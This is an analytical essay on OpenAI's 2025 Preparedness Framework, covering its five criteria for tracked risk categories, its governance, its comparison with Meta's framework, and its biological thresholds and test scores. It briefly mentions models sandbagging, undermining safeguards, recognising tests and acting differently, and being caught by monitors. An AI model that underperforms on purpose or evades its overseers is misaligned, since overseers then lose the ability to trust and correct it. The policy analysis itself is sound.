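# OpenAI's five criteria for tracked risk categories in its 2025 Preparedness Framework

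## What the Preparedness Framework is and what tracking a risk commits OpenAI to

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities in its AI models and deciding which safeguards a model needs before the company releases it or, in extreme cases, continues developing it. It is one of several frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time. In such a framework, a developer names the capabilities it worries about most, describes the level at which each becomes a serious danger, and commits in advance to what it will do when a model reaches that level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed the idea under the name Responsible Scaling Policies.

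These policies began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union now have rules on how developers document their handling of catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet those rules. When it published that document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers, among other things, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. The Preparedness Framework has a much higher threshold of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

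### The 2023 version

OpenAI published the first text, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December 2023. It had four tracked categories:

- cybersecurity, meaning use of a model to break into or disrupt computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- persuasion, meaning the power to change what people believe or do;
- model autonomy, which took in a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and carry out AI research.

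Each category had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. For weapons, a low-level model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, while a medium-level model gave experts real help. A high rating meant, among other things, that the model enabled someone with an introductory university course in the field to make a known weapon, and a critical rating meant that it enabled anyone to do so. OpenAI called its estimates of these levels speculative.

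OpenAI planned to rate every model before and after adding safeguards, which it called mitigations, and to keep the ratings on a scorecard. It would deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored "high" or below.

OpenAI wrote that its original four risk categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive" and gave its Preparedness team the job of watching for what it called unknown unknowns. If the team found a new kind of catastrophic risk, it would make a case for adding it to the list. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal review body, would assess the case, and OpenAI's leadership would decide. The company described the original four as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, but it published no test that a new category had to pass. It gave mostly practical reasons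 for dividing the risks as it did, such as being able to assign specialists to each area.

### What changed in April 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, adds a test for deciding which capabilities to track, which the earlier version lacked. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets all five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A capability that doesn't meet them all but could contribute to severe harm can become a Research Category, which OpenAI studies further.

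| Category in 2023 | Place in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical: Tracked. Nuclear and radiological: Research |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement: Tracked. Long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation: Research |
| No category of its own | Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and undermining safeguards: Research |

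OpenAI also cut the four levels to two. A model reaches the High threshold when its capabilities significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for instance by letting many more people do what only specialists could do before. It reaches the Critical threshold when it creates a new kind of route to severe harm with "no ready precedent". A model with High capability needs safeguards before deployment and tighter security during development. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

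OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no operational part in its work. That is believable, since neither level had ever blocked a release, but the levels did carry information. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's recent models had already risen to medium on persuasion, and a scale that starts at High cannot record that increase.

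Version 2 also changed the release rule. The 2023 version barred the release of any model rated above medium risk with its safeguards on, which Fortune (2025) summarized as a promise not to release any model above medium risk. A model with dangerous underlying abilities could therefore be released if safeguards lowered its score enough. OpenAI checked this by re-running the same capability tests on the safeguarded model. Version 2 calls that approach flawed, and OpenAI now examines each safeguard separately and asks whether together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is probably a better way to find out whether a safeguard works, because a model that refuses test questions may still give way to a determined attacker, but the decision now depends on how someone interprets that phrase rather than on a rating.

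### What tracking sets in motion

For each Tracked Category, OpenAI keeps a threat model that describes who or what could cause the harm, by which steps, and how an AI system would help. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews and approves it. OpenAI uses the threat model to set thresholds, which describe concrete things an AI model might do or help someone do. For example, an AI model reaches the High threshold for biology if it can give a person with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological threat.

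OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an earlier safety review has not addressed. This includes every frontier model it plans to release. It also includes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) used only inside the company, if they substantially advance the frontier, and existing models whose conditions of use change a great deal, such as when OpenAI lets customers retrain a model or publishes its weights (the numbers that make it run). The framework does not cover minor updates unless they bring an unexpected jump in ability. The SAG decides unclear cases.

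OpenAI then tests what each covered model can do, in what it calls capability evaluations. It tries to measure what a capable attacker could get out of the model, so it uses the strongest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release. Most of the tests are automated, which lets OpenAI repeat them at every release, and for each one it sets a score in advance that indicates the model may be near a threshold. OpenAI also uses slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, to check that the automated tests measure the right thing.

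The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive. OpenAI bases the decision on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, rather than on a test score alone.

If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, matters more. It lists how this particular deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each way with safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work, and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI considers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which pursue harmful ends on their own. It might stop malicious users with refusals, monitoring or restricted access. For a misaligned model, the evidence might be that humans and other AI systems reliably catch bad actions before they do damage.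 The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose others.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, describes how the safeguards required at High capability differ by category. Biological and chemical capability requires security controls and, for external release, safeguards against misuse. Cybersecurity requires the same, and probably also safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely in-house. Self-improvement requires only security controls. The commentary also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability. For all three categories, version 2 required the company to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

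OpenAI may loosen its safeguard requirements only if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI first acted on the upper threshold in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported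 this progress and announced plans to revise the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It launched Astra two days later, along with a *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had written down the threshold that prompted this response more than a year earlier, though whether the response was strong enough is debatable.

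For major releases, OpenAI also commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the evaluations for each Tracked Category, its reasoning for the release decision and, for models past the High threshold, information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarise these to protect safety or intellectual property.

### What a Research Category gets instead

For a Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model further, work on better ways to measure the capability, and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". The SAG receives periodic reviews and considers whether there is enough evidence to recommend a change in practice. None of these commitments requires testing before a release, and Research Categories have no High or Critical levels.

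Some Research Categories still affect releases indirectly. If a model has High capability in a Tracked Category such as cybersecurity, and OpenAI finds that the model can also undermine its own safeguards, then OpenAI has to show that the cybersecurity safeguards are sufficient despite that ability. This obligation applies only if the model has reached a threshold in a Tracked Category.

### Who decides

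The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which here means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the SAG's chair and members, who are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company and serve one-year terms. Leadership also makes every final decision on deployment, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can act without the SAG. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

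Much of this structure dates from 2023, though the earlier version gave the board a slightly larger role. Leadership was to consult the board on appointments to the SAG, and the board was to receive documents without having to ask. The 2023 version also assigned the testing and a monthly report to the Preparedness team, but version 2 does not assign those duties to a named team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

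*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) concludes that the chief executive can deploy dangerous capabilities unilaterally and that accountability to the board is requested but not required. The framework's text supports the first conclusion, although the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. The paper's further claim that the policy does not require evaluation of any risk is harder to accept, since OpenAI states without qualification that every covered model undergoes the automated tests. However, version 2 gives no outside party the power to hold the company to that statement.

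The same people decide which categories are on the list. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides.

### Why the choice of category matters

A capability that OpenAI doesn't track has no threshold of its own, so OpenAI hasn't committed in advance to hold a model back at any level of that capability. This is why Zvi Mowshowitz objects, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that the policy applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. The 2023 version did at least include a line for unknown unknowns on its sample scorecard. OpenAI can reply, correctly, that it has other safety policies for harms outside the framework. It can also argue that no one can set a threshold for a danger they can't describe.

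Persuasion, which OpenAI used as a worked example in 2023, shows the practical difference. In the example, a newly trained model rates high on persuasion before safeguards. OpenAI halts deployment until safeguards lower the rating to medium and tightens security so that foreign disinformation groups cannot steal the model, and the board receives the documentation. Under version 2, OpenAI could still respond to the same finding through its usage rules and misuse monitoring, but the Preparedness Framework would not require it to delay the release.

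## The five criteria and what each one requires

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lists five criteria, and a risk must meet all of them. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes capabilities that meet the criteria as a priority "to prepare in advance". Advance preparation is expensive, and it makes most sense for harms that a company can foresee and test for but could not remedy afterwards.

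OpenAI was still using this text in September 2026. When it judged that its model Astra had reached Critical cybersecurity capability, it linked to the April 2025 announcement as the framework it was applying. Its August 2026 plan to revise the framework concerned monitoring, alignment and security, and OpenAI did not mention the criteria in it.

### Plausible

OpenAI must be able to identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm in the capability area", and frontier AI must enable that pathway. A causal pathway is a chain of steps that leads from something a model can do to deaths or financial losses. It usually includes a person who wants to cause the harm, the step that currently stops them, and the help that would get them past it. For example, someone with basic laboratory training might try to make a known pathogen, keep failing, and ask a model what went wrong. A general fear that AI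 will make the world less stable doesn't qualify until someone specifies the steps. A disaster that would happen the same way without AI doesn't qualify either.

The criterion sets no minimum probability. A pathway to disaster passes if someone can trace its steps, whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in ten million. This makes the criterion easy to meet, because a thoughtful analyst can trace such a pathway from almost any powerful technology.

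OpenAI considers likelihood at two other points. It first asks whether a capability presents "a real risk of severe harm", and once a model has crossed a threshold, it evaluates how likely the harm is under the planned conditions of release. It gives no number at either point. A number would be hard to defend because there are no past AI-enabled epidemics on record from which to estimate one. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote, saying that past deployments are informative about existing risks but that it may also need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

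### Measurable

OpenAI must be able to "construct or adopt" tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". The tests measure a proxy for the harm, such as whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, because measuring the harm itself could mean releasing a pathogen. A capability fails this criterion if the tasks are easy to score but have little to do with whether anyone gets hurt, or if a good test needs information that the company cannot get. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to research status partly for the second reason, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

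Taken literally, "can construct" covers tests that do not exist yet. But OpenAI's announcement describes Tracked Categories as areas "where we have mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". A capability that researchers could build a good test for next year would meet the criterion but not fit that description. Even mature tests give limited information. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a passing score does not establish that the model has reached it.

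Unlike the other criteria, the measurability criterion depends on the tests available to OpenAI, so a capability can start or stop qualifying while the danger stays the same. If a university laboratory publishes a good test, a capability may start to qualify. If models then learn to recognise the test and behave differently during it, the test stops tracking the danger. On a literal reading, the capability then no longer qualifies, even though most people would want more caution at that point.

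There is still a good argument for requiring measurability. Tracking a capability commits OpenAI to act when a model reaches a threshold, which it can't do reliably if nobody can tell when that has happened. But OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a tracked capability's threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Poor measurement can therefore lead to more safeguards for a capability OpenAI already tracks, even though it is a reason not to start tracking an untracked one.

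### Severe

There must be "a plausible threat model within the capability area that would create severe harm". In a footnote, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Taken literally, those plurals mean at least about 2,000 people or $200 billion, though OpenAI gives no exact cut-off.

The severity criterion depends on how much harm would result if the scenario in the threat model happened, regardless of how unlikely it is. A deadly engineered epidemic easily meets this criterion, but a poisoning that could kill at most 300 people does not.

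In 2023, OpenAI used the same dollar figure but referred to the severe harm or death of "many individuals", which might mean far fewer than thousands. It also said its definition included existential risk, which usually means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The footnote in version 2 omits this statement, although human extinction would still meet its definition.

The poisoning would meet the lower legal threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The financial threshold in version 2 is at least 200 times as high. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it reflects the company's own approach rather than legal requirements. It set the version 2 threshold so high because it wanted the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size.

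The footnote gives no period over which to count the damage and doesn't specify whether it must come from one event. It also doesn't specify whether "economic damage" means only the victims' losses or includes wider costs such as lost output. These gaps matter a great deal for a harm spread thinly over many people and several years, but hardly at all for an explosion or a blackout.

### Net new

It must currently be impossible to bring about the outcome "as described" with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI's description includes the scale of the harm, who causes it and what it costs them, and a change in any one of these is enough to meet this criterion.

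That makes "net new" broader than it sounds. States have made nerve agents for decades, so a state making one is not a new outcome, but a lone chemistry graduate making one might be, because of the actor. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, is old, but a single group attacking 10,000 hospitals at once could count as new because of the scale. A type of fraud that used to need a staffed call centre could count because of the lower cost.

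OpenAI sets no minimum for the size of the change. Strictly speaking, if AI makes an existing severe harm 2% cheaper to cause, it allows an outcome that nobody could previously achieve "for that cost". Presumably no one at OpenAI would apply the criterion that way, but someone still has to choose how finely to describe an outcome, and almost any outcome counts as new if it is described in enough detail.

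OpenAI gives tools "available as of 2021" as its example of existing tools. It doesn't explain the choice, but 2021 was the last full year before ChatGPT, so it is a reasonable baseline for a time when the public had search engines but no capable AI assistant. In 2023, OpenAI compared a model's weapons advice with textbooks and search engines, but didn't specify a date for those resources.

The date is needed because the tools "currently" available change over time. Suppose a model released in 2024 gave criminals some dangerous ability. By 2026 that model would be an existing tool, so the same ability in a newer model would not be new compared with everything on the market. With a fixed baseline, the ability still counts as new however many models have it.

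The disadvantage is that comparing a model with the tools of 2021 becomes more artificial every year. To reach the High threshold for biology, a model must help novices more than "unlimited access" to those tools would, so a researcher who wants to test this on people today has to reconstruct an internet without AI. OpenAI kept the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but its thresholds for AI self-improvement compare a model's effect with the pace of research in 2024.

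### Instantaneous or irremediable

Once the outcome has occurred, its severe harms must be either "immediately felt" or "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". A capability fails this criterion only if the harm comes slowly and people could feasibly remedy it.

| | Someone could feasibly remedy the harm | No feasible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Felt at once | Passes: a blackout that causes vast losses overnight, with power back the next day | Passes: an explosion that kills thousands |
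| Felt slowly | Fails: a gradual decline in the quality of news that publishers can correct | Passes: an epidemic that no vaccine or quarantine can contain |

The speed of the harm is measured from when the outcome occurs, however long the preparations took. If attackers spend two years inside a power company's network and then switch off the supply in one evening, the harm is instantaneous.

Harm is "irremediable" if no one could feasibly contain or repair it after it starts. This is different from being permanent, since every death is permanent but health workers may still be able to stop an epidemic before it kills thousands. A vaccine that takes a year to develop may be feasible for a rich government, but it can't help people who die in the first six months. OpenAI doesn't specify who must be able to provide the remedy or how quickly, and it gives no time limit for "immediately".

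The criterion presumably exists because some harms can't be handled after release. If a harm develops slowly and people can fix it, a company can release a model, watch what happens and change course. If an attack could kill thousands of people in a day, the company has to prepare beforehand, because changing course afterward would be too late to prevent the deaths.

This is less convincing if people don't notice a slow harm or can't agree on its cause, because a feasible remedy doesn't help if nobody uses it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a later version of the policy that OpenAI drew on for its criteria, acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may "unfold gradually or be partially remediable". It calls these harms serious but leaves them to Meta's other safety processes.

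### How the criteria fit together

A capability must meet all five criteria, so greatly exceeding one cannot make up for failing another. A capability that might lead to human extinction fails if nobody knows how to test for it, while a well-understood capability that might kill 3,000 people can pass. OpenAI's list is therefore not a ranking of dangers by size.

The five criteria probably amount to four in practice, because "plausible" and "severe" overlap so heavily. "Plausible" requires a causal pathway to severe harm, and "severe" requires a plausible threat model that would create severe harm. A threat model is largely a description of such a pathway, so it is hard to think of a capability that would meet one criterion and fail the other.

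It is also unclear how far the list binds OpenAI. The sentence introducing it reads like a rule that OpenAI treats a capability as a Tracked Category if it meets the criteria. But in the paragraph before, OpenAI describes a "holistic" assessment that draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies, the US government and legal requirements. If OpenAI finds a real risk of severe harm through this assessment, it "may decide" to monitor the capability as a Tracked or Research Category.

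On the stricter reading, OpenAI judges whether each criterion holds and then has to follow the result. On the looser reading, it could decline to track a capability even after finding that it meets all five. The stricter reading is more natural, since the criteria would otherwise have little purpose, but the word "may" also allows the looser one.

The criteria apply to individual risks, but OpenAI's list consists of whole categories, so one qualifying risk is enough to bring in an entire area. Cybersecurity, for instance, includes many crimes that fall far short of severe harm. These crimes don't get a threshold just because they share a Tracked Category with a catastrophic attack, since OpenAI writes its thresholds around specific threat models.

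How OpenAI divides risks into categories also affects which ones it tracks. In 2023, nuclear and biological weapons shared a category, so a strong case for tracking one was enough to keep both on the list. After OpenAI separated them, nuclear weapons did not meet the criteria on their own.

### Net new and marginal risk

The "net new" criterion is easy to confuse with what OpenAI calls marginal risk. OpenAI considers whether people could cause the same harm without frontier AI, which helps it decide whether to track a capability. To assess marginal risk, it looks at the models other developers have already released, and the result can affect how strong its own safeguards must be.

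If a rival released a model that guided novices through making a known biological weapon and rarely refused, OpenAI would keep tracking and testing for that capability. It would still count as net new because nobody could get such help in 2021. But under the marginal-risk clause, OpenAI could lower the safeguards it requires for its own models. OpenAI reasons that the rival's release raises the danger in the world and limits how much its own safeguards can reduce that danger. An attacker refused by OpenAI's model could use the rival's instead.

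The clause drew criticism in April 2025, as Fortune reported. One worry is that every developer will stay only slightly more careful than the least careful one while standards fall across the industry. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the other developer and to share information that supports this claim, so it could never have the weakest safeguards, but its safeguards could still become much weaker.

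Rivals' models also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a release has sufficient safeguards, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence about how other developers protect their models. This doesn't in itself allow OpenAI to lower a standard. However, OpenAI commits to announcing only formal adjustments under the marginal-risk clause, so outsiders may not learn how much weight a rival's model had in a particular decision.

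Because the "net new" criterion uses a fixed baseline, a careless release by a rival might lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards but would give it no reason to stop testing. If OpenAI instead compared harms with whatever its rivals had released, one such release could remove a category from the tracked list.

### What OpenAI took from Meta

Most of the test is not original to OpenAI, which writes in a footnote that Meta's Frontier AI Framework informed the criteria "in part". Meta (2025) issued version 1.1 of that framework on 3 February, ten weeks before OpenAI issued version 2 of its own. Meta used four criteria to choose which catastrophic outcomes to cover, and a risk had to satisfy all four.

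| Criterion | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway, with at least one threat scenario that testers can simulate | A causal pathway that frontier AI enables |
| Measurable | No separate criterion | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm |
| Catastrophic (Meta) or severe (OpenAI) | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | A plausible threat model that would create severe harm, with figures for casualties and damage |
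| Net new | Not achievable at that scale, by that actor or for that cost with existing tools | The same, with the 2021 example and the condition "without access to frontier AI" |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Impacts felt at once, or inevitable for lack of a feasible remedy | Almost the same words |

OpenAI made "measurable" a separate criterion, but Meta had already included part of the idea under "plausible". Meta required "simulatable threat scenarios" so that its approach would be practical and based on evidence. Its testers try to act out an essential part of the route to disaster, whereas OpenAI's criterion requires tests of abilities that closely track the danger. OpenAI's change also helps explain why two of its criteria overlap. Meta's "plausible" covered a pathway that testers could simulate, and its "catastrophic" covered only the size of the harm. OpenAI moved testing out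 of "plausible" and added a plausible threat model to its version of "catastrophic", so the two now require nearly the same thing.

OpenAI's edits to "net new" are small but useful. Meta's wording had no fixed date and did not exclude AI from the existing tools, so a harm could have stopped being new once an earlier model made it possible. Meta also introduced scale, actor and cost with "i.e.", which implies a complete list, while OpenAI wrote "including", which allows other differences such as speed. Meta later made similar changes in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which uses "e.g." and adds the condition "without access to general-purpose AI".

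The companies also apply the criteria to different things. Meta starts with outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill, and then works out which capabilities would contribute to them. Meta argues that this avoids exaggerating a risk just because a model has a certain capability. OpenAI lists areas of capability, but its criteria are written for judging risks, probably because it adapted a test for outcomes to a policy about capabilities. For example, the phrase "once realized" makes sense for an epidemic but not for skill in biology.

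Meta's later framework still has four criteria, none of which is measurability. But Meta does consider measurability when addressing the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. It concentrates on outcomes with "more mature, measurable threat models" and sets others aside for further research, much as OpenAI does with its Research Categories.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose feedback informs OpenAI's risk assessments, uses similar language in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (June 2025). The report describes large-scale harms with a credible pathway and effects that could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered". This shared vocabulary makes companies' policies easier to compare, but it is weak evidence that the criteria are right, because the companies learn from one another's documents.

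### An invented example: large-scale fraud

In a hypothetical case, criminals use AI agents to run scams from start to finish, and every year 10 million people lose $5,000 each, for a total of $50 billion. Nobody dies, and none of these losses would have occurred without AI.

The case is plausible in OpenAI's sense. Meta lists widespread economic damage from fraud among its catastrophic outcomes and describes a scenario in which AI gains victims' trust, evades detection and moves the money. The risk is probably measurable, because testers can check whether a model can use the necessary tools and carry out a long plan. It is net new if criminals using 2021 tools could not have reached as many people, or could have done so only at a much higher cost.

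Whether the campaign is severe depends on the period over which losses are added up. One year's $50 billion is well below "hundreds of billions", but four years' losses come to $200 billion. There is a reasonable argument for adding them together, because nobody would judge an epidemic by its deaths on a single day. But without a time limit, which OpenAI doesn't provide, a harm that costs $1 billion a year would also become severe after two centuries. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower threshold and uses the words "a single incident", but it's unclear whether the whole campaign counts as one incident or as 10 million small ones.

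The answer also depends on whose losses must be "immediately felt", because each victim feels the $5,000 loss at once, but the combined $200 billion loss takes four years to build up.

| | Count one year's losses | Add up four years' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Each victim's loss must be felt at once | Fails: $50 billion is not severe | Passes all five |
| The total loss must be felt at once | Fails: $50 billion is not severe | Fails, unless there is no feasible remedy |

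The fraud counts as instantaneous only if we judge severity by the total loss and speed by how quickly each victim is harmed. That is hard to defend, because OpenAI requires the "severe harms" themselves to be felt immediately, and a loss of $5,000 is not a severe harm under its definition. To meet the criterion, the fraud would therefore have to be irremediable. It probably isn't, since over four years banks could delay suspicious payments and AI companies could close the criminals' accounts, but it would be if the criminals kept adapting faster than every feasible defence.

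Meta used nearly the same wording about timing and included fraud anyway, without explaining how fraud meets that criterion. OpenAI has no threshold for fraud in version 2. In 2023, it mentioned scams under persuasion, a category it has since removed.

If the same criminals emptied $30,000 from each of 10 million bank accounts in one night, the $300 billion loss would be severe and immediate. It would meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion even if the banks could restore every balance within a week. The slower fraud, which would take the same amount over six years, would probably not meet it.

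## Biological and chemical weapons: the category that fits the test most closely

A deliberately caused epidemic fits the five criteria much more clearly than fraud does. It could kill far more than a few thousand people, biologists can describe the steps that would lead to it, and withdrawing an AI model would not stop a disease already spreading. OpenAI's category covers a model's ability to speed up biological and chemical research and open it to more people, for instance by supplying expert knowledge or helping with laboratory work. The same ability helps people develop vaccines and drugs, so OpenAI has good reason not to simply remove it.

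### The High and Critical thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, meaning help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offer. These novices have a basic technical background in a relevant field, so the threshold concerns people like biology students more than complete beginners. OpenAI is concerned that terrorist attacks with existing agents would become more likely and more frequent.

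A model can reach the Critical threshold in two ways. It might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that the CDC, the US public health agency, puts in its top class. Or, when connected to laboratory equipment, it might complete the whole process of engineering or making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI estimates that spreading the ability to create a new agent of this severity could cause millions of deaths.

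| Who makes the threat | Known threat | New threat |
|---|---|---|
| A novice with AI help | High | Not mentioned, but presumably Critical |
| An expert with AI help | No threshold | Critical, if highly dangerous |
| An AI system with laboratory equipment and no human | Critical, if the threat is a regulated biological one | Critical, if the threat is biological |

The High threshold meets the "net new" criterion because novices could make weapons that supposedly only skilled people could make before. An expert's new pathogen meets it more obviously, because nobody has made that pathogen before. A fully automated laboratory might make a pathogen that scientists have known for decades, but making it without a skilled person would be new.

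OpenAI is less explicit about severity at the High threshold. It gives no number of deaths there, and some known threats would kill only a few people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, refers instead to known "severe" threats, which fits the criterion better.

The empty cell in the table represents an expert making a known threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this as an additional scenario that outside experts raised, and OpenAI put safeguards in place for it before launch. But it's not part of the threshold, so a model that helped only experts with known agents would not count as High.

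### The case for each criterion

Version 2 has no point-by-point argument that this category meets the criteria. OpenAI's thresholds and system cards supply much of that argument, and a reader has to infer the rest.

| Criterion | What OpenAI states | What a reader has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A step-by-step threat model for a known respiratory virus | Someone with the motive would persist through all the steps |
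| Measurable | Tests of knowledge and troubleshooting, with laboratory studies as a further check | Test scores closely track the danger |
| Severe | Millions of deaths at the Critical threshold | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries at the High threshold |
| Net new | The help must go beyond the tools of 2021 | Novices could not succeed with those tools |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | "Few available societal safeguards" against a new agent | The same is true of at least some known agents |

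The threat model is the most developed part of the case. For ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, OpenAI worked with specialists in biosecurity and virology to map how an attacker might obtain or modify a respiratory virus. They looked for critical steps that an attacker can't skip, that are common to states, terrorist groups and lone attackers, and where AI would provide central help. They concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. This is the kind of causal pathway the criterion requires, and the weeks or months of questioning also give OpenAI time to notice a suspicious account. OpenAI acknowledges that the analysis depends on assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort.

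The last criterion is less straightforward, because a slow epidemic has to qualify as irremediable and health authorities have vaccines or treatments for some known pathogens. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that AI can help scientists identify threats earlier and develop new countermeasures. If that made enough outbreaks containable, a slow epidemic could in principle no longer qualify. For now, new countermeasures take too long, so the category still seems to meet the criterion.

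### Biological tests stand in for chemical ones

OpenAI tracks chemical weapons but doesn't rate models on them separately. In a footnote to version 2 of the framework, it promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats. But it says it will prioritise biological evaluations and use them as the indicators for the whole category, because it thinks biological threats could be more severe. OpenAI repeated this policy in the system cards for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

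The claim about severity is reasonable. A contagious disease can spread far beyond the people an attacker reaches directly, while a chemical harms only those exposed to it. In 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. They killed more than a dozen people and sent thousands to hospital, most of them without grave injuries, so the attack probably fell short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Larger chemical disasters are possible, though, as in 1984, when a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

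Biology is more dangerous than chemistry, but that doesn't make a biology test a good measure of skill in chemistry. Growing a virus and synthesising a nerve agent require different techniques, and a model could be better at explaining one than the other. Using biological tests for both is safe as long as models reach the biological threshold first, because OpenAI then treats the whole category as High. If a model became dangerous in chemistry first, the biological tests could miss it.

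Using one test for both also affects the safeguards. OpenAI built a two-stage filter for ChatGPT agent, in which a fast classifier picked out content related to biology and a slower reasoning model then judged whether it was dangerous. A question about a nerve agent might never reach the second stage, leaving the model's own training and OpenAI's general monitoring to deal with it. During testing, OpenAI did hire chemistry experts as well as biosecurity experts to probe whether ChatGPT agent could help design new threats.

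The Critical threshold is even more focused on biology. Its automation clause mentions only biological threats, and all four tests OpenAI used to assess GPT-6 Astra against it were biological. If OpenAI had separated chemical weapons from biological ones, as it did with nuclear weapons, it would have needed to show that it could measure chemical capability separately. OpenAI could probably do that, but the combined category doesn't require it.

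### Written tests for a laboratory problem

Making a biological weapon takes physical work in a wet lab, where people handle living cells and liquids. Much of the skill is tacit, learned by practice and seldom written down. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning this skill and working out why an experiment failed. It therefore uses automated tests in which the model troubleshoots laboratory procedures in writing.

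OpenAI used four such tests to assess GPT-6 Astra against the High threshold. For each test, it set an indicative score, or warning level, based on how experts performed.

| Type of test | Questions | Indicative score | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
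| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

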